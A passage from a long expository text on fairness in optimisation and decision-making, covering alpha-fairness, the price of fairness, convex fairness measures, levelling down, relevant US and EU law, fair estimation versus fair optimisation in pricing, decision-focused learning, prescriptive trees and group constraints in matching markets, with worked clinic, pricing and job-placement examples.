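Moving from the solution to any other allocation changes the parties' benefits by percentages that add up to zero or less. If the set of possible benefits is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible allocations is also possible, this implies that each of the n parties gets at least 1/n of the most it could get if the others got nothing.

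Alpha-fairness includes both as special cases. For α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, it maximises

(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

and for α = 1 it maximises the sum of the logarithms. With α = 0 the function is the total benefit, and as α grows it approaches max-min fairness.

Suppose a city has 12 hours of a mobile clinic's time to divide between two districts. The clinic can treat three people an hour in district A, where patients live close together, and one an hour in district B.

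| Rule | Hours, A and B | People treated, A and B | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total (α = 0) | 12 and 0 | 36 and 0 | 36 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 9 and 3 | 27 and 3 | 30 | 17% |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 6 and 6 | 18 and 6 | 24 | 33% |
| α = 2 | 4.4 and 7.6 | 13.2 and 7.6 | 20.8 | 42% |
| Max-min fairness (α → ∞) | 3 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 18 | 50% |

Proportional fairness splits the hours equally between the districts, whatever their treatment rates, and 24 people are treated in total. Max-min fairness equalises the number of people treated in each district, so the district where treatment is slower gets three times as many hours, and the total is 18. Someone who asks for "equal treatment" of the districts could mean either.

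Chen and Hooker explain α through an exchange rate. If party j is better off than party i, one more unit for i justifies a loss of up to (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units for j. Suppose district A's benefit is twice district B's. One more patient treated in B then justifies treating up to two fewer in A with α = 1, and up to eight fewer with α = 3. In the clinic example, moving an hour from A to B always means treating three fewer patients in A and one more in B, so for any positive, finite α the best allocation is where the exchange rate equals 3.

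Few organisations have a view about such exchange rates in advance, and Chen and Hooker think it is unclear how to choose α for a given application. They build on an earlier scheme that gives priority to parties whose benefit is within Δ of the worst-off party's, where Δ is in the same units as the benefit. For the clinic, Δ would be a number of patients, which a city council could discuss more easily than an exponent.

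Another way to make the choice easier is to set a minimum on a familiar index. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, note that modellers who use alpha-fairness usually solve the problem for several values of α and check a fairness index afterwards. Their method puts the index in a constraint from the start. The index is

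(u₁ + … + uₙ)² / (n × (u₁² + … + uₙ²))

The index is 1 when all benefits are equal and 1/n when one party has everything. Sundar and colleagues show that a minimum on the index is a convex constraint, so adding it keeps a convex problem convex. Raising the minimum never increases the best achievable objective, which makes it simple to search for an acceptable trade-off. In the clinic example, a minimum of 0.8 gives the equal split of hours.

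### How much fairness can cost in the worst case

In 2011, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved limits on the price of fairness that hold for any convex set of possible benefits, provided that every party has the same maximum achievable benefit. For n parties, the limits are

proportional fairness: price ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

max-min fairness: price ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

These limits are 8.6% and 11.1% with two parties and 47% and 67% with ten, so they are reassuring only when there are few parties. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) shows that the limit for proportional fairness is exact only when the number of parties is a perfect square, and lowers it to 6.7% for two parties.

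The clinic example has two parties, and its prices of fairness, 33% and 50%, exceed the theorem's equal-maximum limits for two parties. Those limits do not apply here because the largest possible benefit is 36 for district A and 12 for district B.

Measuring each district's benefit as a fraction of its own maximum would not fix this. Both maximums would be 1 and every way of dividing the 12 hours would have a total of exactly 1, so the price of any fairness requirement would be zero. The rescaling would have removed the fact that an hour treats more people in district A. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* explains that such rescaling is harmless when utilities only describe each party's own preferences, but not when they measure something that people can compare, such as years of life, hours of delay or money. Most problems in operations management involve comparable quantities like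 these.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis also derived looser limits on the price of fairness for unequal maximums, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* improves on them. Its limits are highest when one party could gain a lot and the others very little, and they approach 100% as the number of parties grows. Differences in how well a hospital can identify need can also raise the price, as the unbounded prices under scarce capacity showed. Managers should therefore compute the price for their own problem rather than rely on a general limit.

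### Convex fairness measures

With more than two groups, there are many ways to measure how unequal an allocation is. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness*, list eight common ones, including the range (the highest benefit minus the lowest), the standard deviation and the Gini deviation (the sum of the differences between all pairs). All eight belong to a class they call convex fairness measures.

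A measure φ in this class is zero when everyone has the same benefit and positive otherwise. It changes continuously with the benefits and does not depend on which party has which benefit. Adding the same amount to every benefit leaves φ unchanged, and doubling every benefit doubles φ. It is also convex, so the value of φ for the average of two allocations is never more than the average of their two values.

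The simplest members of the class sort the benefits from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and compute a weighted sum:

φ(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

The weights sum to zero and never decrease from one position to the next. The lowest weight is negative and the highest is positive, so φ falls when the worst-off party gains and rises when the best-off party gains. With four groups, the range has weights −1, 0, 0, 1 and the Gini deviation has weights −6, −2, 2, 6. Suppose one plan gives the groups benefits of 0, 5, 5 and 10, and another gives them 0, 0, 10 and 10. The range is 10 for both plans, but the Gini deviation is 60 for the first and 80 for the second because it also depends on the middle groups' benefits.

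Tsang and Shehadeh prove that every convex fairness measure is the largest of such weighted sums over some set of weights. This means that a decision-maker who cannot settle on one set of weights can include several and guard against the worst case. It also gives a common way to solve the problems. The difficulty with sorted benefits is that nobody knows the order until the optimiser has chosen an allocation. For a single set of weights, Tsang and Shehadeh avoid sorting by adding variables λᵢ and θⱼ and solving

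minimise the sum of all λᵢ and θⱼ

subject to λᵢ + θⱼ ≥ uᵢwⱼ for every party i and position j

This works because the sorted order gives the largest weighted sum and the constraints cover every possible order. If the benefits and the other constraints are linear, the whole problem is linear.

With two groups, every convex fairness measure equals c|u₁ − u₂| for some positive number c, so choosing the standard deviation instead of the range only rescales the limit or the penalty.

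The choice between a limit and a penalty still matters. In the clinic example, the city could maximise the total minus γ times the gap between the districts. Moving one hour from A to B lowers the total by 2 and the gap by 4. If γ is below 0.5, district A gets all 12 hours, and if γ is above 0.5, hours move to B until each district has nine patients treated. A limit of 12 on the gap selects the equal split of hours, but no value of γ selects it as the only solution. In larger problems where each extra hour in a district treats fewer people than the last, changing γ would have a more gradual effect.

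### Levelling down

Convex fairness measures do not change when the same amount is added to everyone's outcome. They therefore give a score of zero both to an allocation that treats nine patients in each district and to one that treats none. This means an equality requirement can be satisfied by making one group worse off without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down.

Suppose that only three people in district B need treatment, so the clinic has no use for more than three hours there. A constraint that equalises the number of people treated then has this effect:

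| Rule | Hours used, A and B | People treated, A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers treated | 1 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Floor of 3 in each district | 9 and 3 | 27 and 3 | 30 |

Under the equality constraint, the clinic stands idle for eight of its 12 hours and 24 people in district A go without treatment, with no benefit to district B. A floor gives district B the same three treatments and lets the clinic use its remaining time in A. Leximax gives the same result, because once B cannot gain any more, it maximises the benefit of A.

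A penalty that is too large can also cause levelling down. With the objective u₁ + u₂ − γ|u₁ − u₂|, treating one more patient in the better-off district adds 1 to the total and γ to the penalty. If γ is greater than 1, treating that patient lowers the objective, so the optimiser leaves them untreated. Keeping γ at or below 1 prevents this. The generalised Gini function, which also weights sorted benefits, avoids the problem by using only positive weights.

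Chen and Hooker make the related objection that equality measures give no particular priority to people who have little. A transfer between two millionaires can improve an equality measure as much as a transfer to someone very poor.

A floor may be impossible to reach, whereas equality alone never makes a problem infeasible, because giving everyone nothing satisfies any equality constraint. If the city required at least four treatments in district B, the problem would have no solution. The modeller can find the highest feasible floor by first solving the max-min problem. The city also has to choose the level of the floor, and a low one permits very large gaps above it.

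### Constraints or preferences over outcomes

Some researchers doubt that modellers should use formal fairness constraints. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that requiring equal error rates or banning the use of group membership can harm the groups these rules are meant to protect. In most cases they prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks similarly. They allow exceptions where decisions have wider effects, as when a bank might use different lending standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

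Chohlas-Wood and colleagues turn this consequentialist view, which judges a decision by its results, into an optimisation method. The decision-maker first states preferences over outcomes, including any preference for equality, and the optimiser then finds the policy with the highest value:

value = expected benefit − Σ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending overall|

Each λ_g represents how much benefit the decision-maker would give up to bring group g's spending closer to the average. The modeller can replace each absolute value with an extra variable, which makes the problem linear. With 1,000 types of people, ten groups and five possible actions, a standard solver takes one or two seconds.

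*Designing Equitable Algorithms* illustrates the trade-off with another simulation of court rides. The policy that produces the most extra appearances, 730, gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents, who live farther from the courthouse. Giving them half of the rides reduces the number by less than 3%, to 710. In a survey of 144 Americans about a similar trade-off, only 19% chose the policy with the most appearances. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half of the rides to go to Black clients on average, but individual answers varied widely within each party. They conclude that a fixed rule may not match what people want. However, the most common choice in the survey of 144 people was to match the population's demographics, as demographic parity requires in this case.

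One argument for constraints is that outsiders can check them, and they can check demographic parity without outcome data. To check whether an office had maximised its stated value function, an auditor would need the office's weights and its estimates of how much each ride would help. The office could also defend almost any allocation by adjusting the weights afterwards.

Constraints can also limit the harm when the objective is wrong. Suppose the city counts patients treated, but each treatment in district B does four times as much good because patients there have gone without care for longer. The true benefit per hour is then 3 in A and 4 in B. Maximising the number of patients gives a true benefit of 36, while the equal split of hours gives 42. The constraint on hours raises the true total because it does not depend on the mistaken estimate. A constraint on estimated outcomes would offer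 less protection because it uses the same estimates as the objective. Even a constraint on places can make outcomes worse, as in the hospital where demographic parity would have reduced the share of places going to Black patients.

The objective may also be uncertain rather than wrong. Hutter (2019), in *Fairness without Regret*, gives an example of six applicants for two university places. Giving IQ and grades equal weight selects two men, with a combined score of 22, and a quota of at least 30% women reduces the best score to 21. But the equal weights were arbitrary. If the university lowers the weight on IQ from 0.5 to 0.35, the best two applicants are a man and a woman, without a quota. Hutter proposes that organisations agree on a range of reasonable objectives and choose the fairest of the solutions that are optimal for at least one of them. This works only if some reasonable objective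 leads to a fair solution, and Hutter acknowledges that perfect fairness may be out of reach.

Some people value a constraint for its own sake. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* accepts that someone may reasonably think it wrong to base medical decisions on race, even if leaving race out harms patients' health. For those who care mainly about results, the consequentialist method is better when the organisation can measure benefits well and is willing to publish its weights. When the benefit estimates are doubtful, a floor on something anyone can count, such as clinic hours, is safer.

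### When the law allows the use of group membership

Many of the best solutions under fairness constraints use a different cut-off for each group, so the decision depends on group membership. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that optimising for parity across protected groups is unlawful in some American contexts.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the main American rules as they stood in 2018. When a government body bases decisions on race, courts examine its reasons strictly and require a compelling interest. The standard example of a permitted use was race-conscious university admissions, but the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 2023 in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban rules out the usual way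 of satisfying demographic parity when a test determines who gets the job.

American law also restricts some policies that never mention a group. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring or housing practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group without adequate justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected a high-school diploma requirement that kept Black employees from promotion and had little to do with the work. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal the statutes under which they are brought.

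European Union law leaves more room for positive action. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 lets member states adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. In public employment, the Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for women in *Kalanke* (1995). In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted priority for a woman over an equally qualified man, provided the employer considered each candidate individually. Favouring a group only to break ties between equal scores is closer to what the court accepted than giving that group a lower cut-off.

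Using group membership to improve a prediction raises a separate legal question from using it to set a cut-off. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That permission covers data processing and does not by itself authorise treating groups differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the US state of Wisconsin has used separate risk tools for men and women because a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk of reoffending. In the diabetes example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, leaving race out of the model would cause nearly 14% of all Asian patients to miss a screening that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of all White patients to have one whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits to them.

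Some fairness requirements need no protected attribute. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker might want similar spending per person across neighbourhoods. A city can also guarantee clinic hours to district B without recording anyone's race.

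## Placing fairness in the estimate, the optimisation or both

A fairness requirement can constrain the training of the predictive model, the optimisation that uses its predictions, or a single procedure that covers both. The same requirement can lead to different prices or allocations depending on where the modeller applies it.

Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, study this choice for a firm that sells one product to two groups of customers. In group g, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises:

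demand = a_g + b_g × price

Here a_g is the size of the market and b_g is a negative slope. A steeper slope means that the group is more sensitive to price. The firm knows a_g, estimates b_g from past sales by least squares, and then charges each group the price that maximises its profit. With a unit cost of c, that price is

price = −a_g / (2b_g) + c/2

A firm that underestimates a group's price sensitivity will therefore overcharge that group.

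### Why equal training losses can hurt customers

A common requirement in fair machine learning is that the model should fit every group equally well. With plenty of data, the average squared error for a group in this model is

(estimated slope − true slope)² × (average squared price) + (variance of the noise)

Ordinary least squares already makes the first term zero in both groups, so the error for the group with noisier demand cannot fall further. The only way to equalise the errors is to get the other group's slope wrong. Because the formula squares the mistake, a slope that is too steep raises the error as much as one that is too flat by the same amount.

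This example uses numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, plus an assumed average squared price of 0.375 for group 0. Group 0 has a market size of 3.8, a true slope of −3.2 and a noise variance of 0.01. Group 1 has a noise variance of 0.25, and the unit cost is 0.1. Equal losses require (slope error)² × 0.375 + 0.01 = 0.25, so the estimated slope for group 0 must be 0.8 too high or too low.

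| Estimated slope for group 0 | Price | Actual demand | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.2 (correct) | 0.64 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| −4.0 | 0.53 | 2.12 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| −2.4 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.19 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what the product is worth to its buyers and what they pay. One solution raises it by about half and the other cuts it by more than half. Both have the same training loss, so a solver may return either. If it picked one at random, the expected surplus would fall from 0.47 to 0.45. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that a random choice lowers expected surplus more generally, up to a certain level of fairness. The requirement doesn't reliably narrow the price gap either. Group 1 pays 0.55 throughout, and the gap of 0.09 either reverses and shrinks to about 0.03 or grows to 0.29.

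This is levelling down applied to a model, since a worse estimate for group 0 does nothing for group 1.

### Fair estimation and fair optimisation

The firm can avoid this problem by placing a requirement on prices or on demand, at either the estimation or the pricing stage. With fair estimation, the firm chooses the slopes that best fit the data among those whose profit-maximising prices meet the requirement, then maximises profit as usual. With fair optimisation, it keeps the ordinary estimates and adds the requirement to the pricing problem.

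Suppose both groups have a market size of 1, the unit cost is $2 and the estimated slopes are −0.08 and −0.05. Suppose also that past prices were similar in both groups and that the firm must close a tenth of the price gap.

| | Price-sensitive group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | $7.25 | $11.00 |
| Fair optimisation | $7.39 | $10.77 |
| Fair estimation | $7.31 | $10.68 |

Both groups pay less under fair estimation than under fair optimisation because the two stages penalise price changes differently. In the optimisation, the penalty is lost profit, which is proportional to the group's slope, so moving the price-sensitive group's price loses 1.6 times as much profit as moving the other price. In the estimation, the penalty is loss of fit, which for small changes is proportional to the fourth power of the slope, so moving the price-sensitive group's price is penalised 6.6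 times as much. Fair estimation therefore barely raises the lower price and mostly cuts the higher one.

Demand fairness reverses the result. Without a constraint, 42% of the price-sensitive group buys the product, compared with 45% of the other group, even though the price-sensitive group pays less. To close this gap, the firm has to cut the lower price and raise the higher one. Fair estimation again adjusts mainly the higher price, which now goes up. To close a tenth of the demand gap, fair optimisation moves each price by about 2 cents, while fair estimation cuts the lower price by 1 cent and raises the higher one by 4 cents.

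Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for small steps towards fairness when the two groups have the same market size and average squared price in the data. Consumers then do better with fair estimation under price fairness, and with fair optimisation under demand fairness. Different data can reverse both results, because a group's slope has more weight in the fit if its past prices were higher. In the example, this would happen if the less sensitive group's average squared price were more than 4.1 times the other group's, which means past prices roughly twice as high. The advantage may also disappear with larger steps. If the firm in the example closes the price gap completely, both methods set a price of $8.69.

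Fair optimisation earns more profit than fair estimation if the estimates are correct. If they are not, constraining the estimates sometimes corrects part of the error, and fair estimation can then earn more.

Under max-min fairness, the two methods give the same result. For prices, the requirement is a cap, so only groups whose price is above it have to change. Lowering their price below the cap would reduce profit in one method and worsen the fit in the other, so both methods set it at the cap. A cap can even raise profit. In one of the paper's examples, an estimation error leads the firm to charge 2.16 when the most profitable price is 2, so a cap of 2 benefits both the firm and its customers.

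The equivalence depends on each group having its own slope. If the firm sets personalised prices from customers' features, everyone's price depends on the same coefficients. A cap applied during estimation changes those coefficients and shifts the whole range of prices, whereas a cap applied during optimisation affects only the prices above it.

### Vaccine prices in Sweden

Elmachtoub and colleagues tested the two methods on data from a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly assigned price. They used 1,151 respondents who had not had the vaccine, and split them into two groups at an income of 20,000 kronor. They then simulated purchases from an assumed demand model, so the results show how the methods behave in a realistic population but not what people would actually buy.

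| Requirement | Fair estimation: profit, consumer surplus | Fair optimisation: profit, consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the price gap closed | −0.7%, +11.4% | no change |
| Whole price gap closed | −0.7%, +6.9% | −0.04%, −0.05% |
| 40% of the demand gap closed | −10.9%, −42.6% | −0.01%, −0.1% |
| Whole demand gap closed | −6.9%, +11.3% | −0.4%, −0.2% |
| Tightest cap on prices | −12.5%, +55.8% | −5.2%, +32.5% |
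| Highest floor on demand | −43.5%, +113.2% | −0.9%, +4.3% |

The results for price fairness agree with the theory. For demand fairness, the paper concludes that fair optimisation is better on every measure, but this is true only until 80% of the gap is closed. When the whole gap is closed, fair estimation gives consumers more, although it costs the seller more profit. A method that moves consumer surplus from −43% to +11% as the requirement tightens would be hard to use. Requiring equal training losses did worse than no constraint, with 8% less consumer surplus and slightly less profit.

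Fair estimation also left a gap in average prices between the income groups when the researchers applied the model to new people, although its constraint held for the people in the training data. Fair optimisation sets the new people's prices directly, so it made the group averages exactly equal. It could equalise only predicted demand, so prediction errors still left a gap in actual demand, as in Osei's experiments.

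### Training the predictor on the decision

Decision-focused learning trains the predictor to reduce decision regret, the loss in the decision objective from acting on predictions instead of the true values. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates the idea with a choice between two routes. The first always has a cost of 1, and the cost of the second depends on a variable x, such as the weather. The decision depends only on whether the predicted cost of the second route is above or below 1. In Liu's data, the true cost crosses 1 when x is about 1. The least-squares line fits the data well but crosses 1 at x = 4, so using it leads to the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits much worse but crosses 1 when x is about 1, so it leads to nearly optimal decisions.

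This approach can help when the model is too simple to represent the true relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Liu notes that when the model can represent the true relationship, it may learn faster with ordinary training. Decision regret leaves out any information in the data that would not change the decision, but that information is still useful for estimating the model.

*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) extends the method to fairness with three losses. Prediction error is the mean squared error over everyone. Error disparity measures how far each group's mean squared error is from the average across groups, so with two groups it is half the difference between their errors. Decision regret uses a version of alpha-fairness as the objective, so it penalises predictions that lead to a less fair allocation.

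To train the model by gradient descent, the modeller needs to know how a small change in each of the model's parameters affects regret. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

change in regret = −(effect of the allocation on the true objective) × (effect of the predictions on the allocation) × (effect of the parameter on the predictions)

The middle factor is the hard one, because the allocation comes out of an optimiser. With a single budget, however, Wang and Chen derive an exact formula. If α = 2 and every unit costs the same, a budget of Q units gives person i

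dᵢ = Q × (1/√rᵢ) / (1/√r₁ + … + 1/√rₘ)

where rᵢ is the predicted benefit per unit. Suppose there are three units for two people, with predicted benefits of 1 and 4. The first person gets two units and the second gets one. The derivative of the first person's allocation with respect to their own prediction is −1/3, so raising the prediction from 1 to 1.1 takes away about 0.03 units. With α = 1 the optimiser spends the same on everyone, whatever the predictions. The derivative is then zero, and regret has no influence on training. With several budgets there is no such formula, so the researchers use software that differentiates the solver's optimality conditions.

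Each of the three losses has its own gradient, and training has to combine these gradients into one step. The simplest way is a weighted sum with fixed weights. But the gradients can conflict, so that a step that reduces one loss increases another. One alternative removes the part of each gradient that points against another gradient. A second treats the weighting as a bargaining problem and recalculates the weights at every step.

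### Where joint training helped

The first experiment used hospital records from Obermeyer and colleagues' study, covering 48,784 patients in two racial groups. Wang and Chen constructed each patient's "benefit" from the number of chronic illnesses and avoidable medical costs, because nobody had observed the true effect of extra care. Each of the 50 training examples was an allocation among 5,000 patients, with a budget of 30% of their total cost. The table gives average results over five runs with α = 2, with regret as a fraction of the size of the best achievable objective. The neural network has two layers of 64 units.

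| Losses used in training | Linear model: regret, error disparity | Neural network: regret, error disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.193, 29.5 | 0.139, 21.2 |
| Decision regret | 0.229, 101.3 | 0.129, 71.0 |
| Prediction error and regret | 0.130, 41.7 | 0.129, 27.3 |
| All three | 0.131, 34.1 | 0.130, 25.3 |

Joint training reduced regret by about a third with the linear model but only by about 7% with the neural network, whose predictions were already good. Training on regret alone made the errors far more unequal, and with the linear model it even led to higher regret than ordinary training on prediction error. Adding the disparity loss made little difference once prediction error was included. Ordinary training had the lowest disparity in the table for both models, so joint training made the allocation fairer but the errors less equal.

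The benefits also depended on α. With the neural network and α at 0.5 or 1.5, joint training had no clear advantage, and some versions did worse. At 0.5, training on regret and disparity gave a regret of 0.061, compared with 0.044 for ordinary training. At α = 4, training on all three losses with fixed weights gave the same results as training on regret alone, including a disparity of 109, presumably because regret had become so large that it swamped the other losses. The negotiation method kept disparity at 24 and had lower regret. But no single way of combining the gradients was best throughout. With the linear model at α = 2, the negotiation method did worse than fixed weights, with a regret of 0.172.

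The second experiment used synthetic data, with three resources to divide among 200 people in two equal groups. Increasing the imbalance between the groups moved their average benefits apart and made the disadvantaged group's data noisier. At the highest imbalance, with the neural network, training on all three losses reduced error disparity from 0.311 to 0.142. But adding only the disparity loss to ordinary training reduced it to 0.174 without differentiating through the optimiser. Regret hardly changed, and the differences between ordinary and joint training were smaller than the variation between runs. With a linear model and a somewhat lower imbalance, joint training reduced regret from 0.345 to 0.288 but doubled the disparity, from 0.189 to 0.384.

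### Learning the decision rule directly

Instead of changing the predictor, an organisation can optimise the rule that turns a person's features into an action. A prescriptive tree is a set of if-then rules, each of which ends in an action such as a price. Subramanian, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Prescriptive Trees via Column Generation*, separate this task into two parts. A "teacher" model predicts what each customer would do at each price, and a "student" optimiser uses those predictions to choose the rules. Let zⱼ equal 1 if the optimiser selects rule j, and let rⱼ be the predicted revenue from the customers it covers. The problem is then

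maximise r₁z₁ + … + r_N z_N

subject to: exactly one selected rule covers each customer, and the optimiser selects at most n rules

A requirement that spans several rules, such as a limit on total demand, is another linear constraint on the z's. A limit on the gap in average price between two groups would also be linear, since each rule contributes a fixed amount to the gap. The modeller can enforce restrictions on a single rule, such as a ban on a combination of features, by never generating rules that break them. There are usually too many possible rules to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds others only if they would improve the solution.

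The student can use fewer features than the teacher, so a shop could predict demand from everything it knows about its customers but leave their personal characteristics out of its pricing rules. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on a grocery chain's strawberry sales. The best unrestricted policy raised predicted revenue by 82.8% over historical prices. A policy that set one price per shop, with the same or a lower price for loyalty card holders, raised it by 65.4%. Leaving out personal features therefore reduced the best predicted revenue by about 9.5%.

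*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes a live pilot in 2023 in which IBM researchers tested a later version of the method with a major airline. The policy set the extra charge for premium seats. Its predictive model used passengers' loyalty status and past spending, but the pricing rules could use only features such as the route, the flight time, the fare class and the number of days before departure. The airline allowed at most 50 rules per market. Other constraints kept sales close to past levels, made prices rise towards departure and stopped two one-way upgrades from costing less than a return upgrade.

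The main fairness protection was a pair of limits on how often the new prices could be higher or lower than the old ones. For price cuts, the constraint was

lower limit ≤ (bookings with a lower price than before) / (all bookings covered) ≤ upper limit

with a similar constraint for price rises. These limits apply to the number of changes and not to their size, so they would not by themselves prevent a few very large increases.

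The airline ruled out a randomised trial because charging similar customers different prices raised legal and ethical concerns. The researchers instead compared 12 test markets with weighted averages of 30 control markets, choosing the weights to match revenue before the pilot. Over 17 weeks, upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in the comparison markets. The gain rose from 0.5% in the first six weeks to 8.9% after that, as the model learned from a wider range of prices.

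Revenue per upgrade rose by 16.4%, while the share of bookings with an upgrade fell by a reported 0.6%. These figures fit the overall gain only if the 0.6 is in percentage points, which would mean the airline sold roughly 8% fewer upgrades per booking. The policy lowered prices more often than it raised them. It lowered them mostly for bookings that had seldom led to an upgrade and raised them where customers had been willing to pay.

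Drissi and colleagues describe the results as fair, but their fairness analysis compares types of booking, not protected groups. A rule based on routes and booking times can still result in one group paying more on average, as in the Amazon case. To limit this gap, an airline would have to estimate how much each rule contributes to it and add the constraint.

### Choosing where to put the requirement

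Where to place a fairness requirement often depends on who controls each stage. If a sales team, or vendor software that nobody can change, sets prices to maximise profit, the data team can build the requirement into the estimates. This works only while the pricing stage keeps the objective the data team assumed. If the organisation buys its predictions or cannot retrain the model, the requirement has to go into the optimisation or the decision rule. The optimisation is also the better place for a requirement that managers expect to adjust, since they can change the limit without retraining the model.

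Joint training requires control of both the prediction and optimisation stages, as well as past cases with known outcomes. It is most promising when the predictor must be simple and its errors strongly affect the allocation. Ordinary training followed by a fair optimiser is still worth testing alongside it, because it takes less work to build and performed about as well in several of Wang and Chen's tests. If staff or regulators need to read the policy, a prescriptive tree is easier to inspect than any of these methods.

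Fair estimation can mislead other departments that use the estimates. In the earlier pricing example, it reached the common price of $8.69 by giving both groups a slope of −0.065. That model predicts that 43.5% of each group will buy, whereas the ordinary estimates predict 30% of the first group and 57% of the second. A warehouse that planned its stock from the fair model would have too much for the first group and too little for the second. The firm would need to keep a separate, unconstrained model for its forecasts, or estimate demand without the fairness requirement and impose it in the optimisation.

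## Matching markets cleared all at once

A matching market assigns people to places, or to each other, without using prices to decide who gets what. School admissions, hospital posts for junior doctors and kidney exchange all work this way. Some collect everyone's information before making all the assignments together, while others, such as refugee resettlement, often have to assign people as they arrive.

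In the care programme, each patient had one score and the hospital enrolled from the top of the list. In a matching market, a person's expected benefit depends on which place they get, so one list may not be enough. Each assignment also takes an option away from everyone else. Schools and hospitals may have preferences too. Places also can't be split, so a person can't be given half a place in one city and half in another.

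### A group floor in the assignment problem

Suppose an agency has to assign two people from group A and two from group B to four places, two in city X and two in city Y. It has estimated each person's chance of finding a job in each city.

| Person | Chance of a job in X | Chance of a job in Y |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| a2 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| b1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| b2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Let pᵢⱼ be person i's chance of a job in city j, and let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if the agency sends person i there and 0 otherwise. The assignment problem is

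maximise the sum of all pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to: each person gets exactly one place, and each city receives at most two people

A floor on group B's average chance of a job adds one more linear constraint:

(0.5x_b1,X + 0.2x_b1,Y + 0.4x_b2,X + 0.2x_b2,Y) / 2 ≥ 0.35

| Rule | People sent to X | Average chance, A and B | Expected jobs | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | a1 and a2 | 0.775 and 0.2 | 1.95 | 0% |
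| Floor of 0.35 for group B | a1 and b1 | 0.6 and 0.35 | 1.90 | 2.6% |
| Equal averages | b1, plus b2 or a1 by lottery | 0.433 and 0.433 | 1.73 | 11% |

The floor lowers the total only slightly because a2 and b1 gain almost the same amount from being in X instead of Y, 0.35 and 0.30. Requiring equal averages lowers it much more. None of the six ways of filling the places gives the two groups the same average, so the agency has to use a lottery. It sends b1 to X for certain and gives the other place there to b2 with probability 5/6 and to a1 with probability 1/6.

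### Why a group constraint can split people

Without the floor, the agency can let each xᵢⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and still find a best solution in whole numbers. Suppose a solution puts half of a2 and half of b1 in X, with the other halves in Y. The agency could move a little more of a2 into X and the same amount of b1 into Y, or do the reverse, without breaking any constraint. The total changes at a constant rate, so at least one of these shifts does not lower it, and the agency can continue that shift until each person is entirely in X or entirely in Y.

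A floor can block this movement. With a floor of 0.3 for group B, the best fractional solution puts two thirds of b1 and one third of a2 in X, for a total of 1.917. Moving more of b1 out of X would violate the floor, and moving more of it into X would lower the total. The best whole-number solution sends a1 and b1 to X, for a total of 1.90.

Limits on the number of people from each group in each city keep the whole-number property if the groups do not overlap. For example, the agency could require at least one of the places in X to go to group B, and the linear program would again send a1 and b1 there. The property can fail when a constraint adds up unequal benefits, as the floor does, or when groups overlap, as ethnicity and income groups usually do.

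For a small problem, a solver can restrict the search to whole-number solutions. In large problems this can take too long, and in some problems no whole-number solution satisfies every constraint.

### Lotteries

The agency can read a fractional solution to the assignment problem as probabilities, because any such solution is equivalent to a lottery over whole assignments. With the floor of 0.3, the agency would send a1 and b1 to X with probability 2/3, and send a1 and a2 there with probability 1/3.

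Allowing lotteries also makes expected jobs fall gradually as the floor rises. Each increase of 0.01 in the floor lowers expected jobs by about 0.003 until the floor reaches 0.35, and by 0.02 after that. This rate is the floor's shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve if the constraint were loosened by one unit. The agency can use it to see where raising the floor further starts to lose many more jobs.

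However, a lottery is fair only before the draw. In the lottery with equal averages, group B ends up ahead by 0.45 to 0.40 five times out of six, and group A by 0.60 to 0.35 the remaining time. An agency can expect these differences to even out only if it repeats the draw for many similar cohorts.

### Rounding with a few extra places

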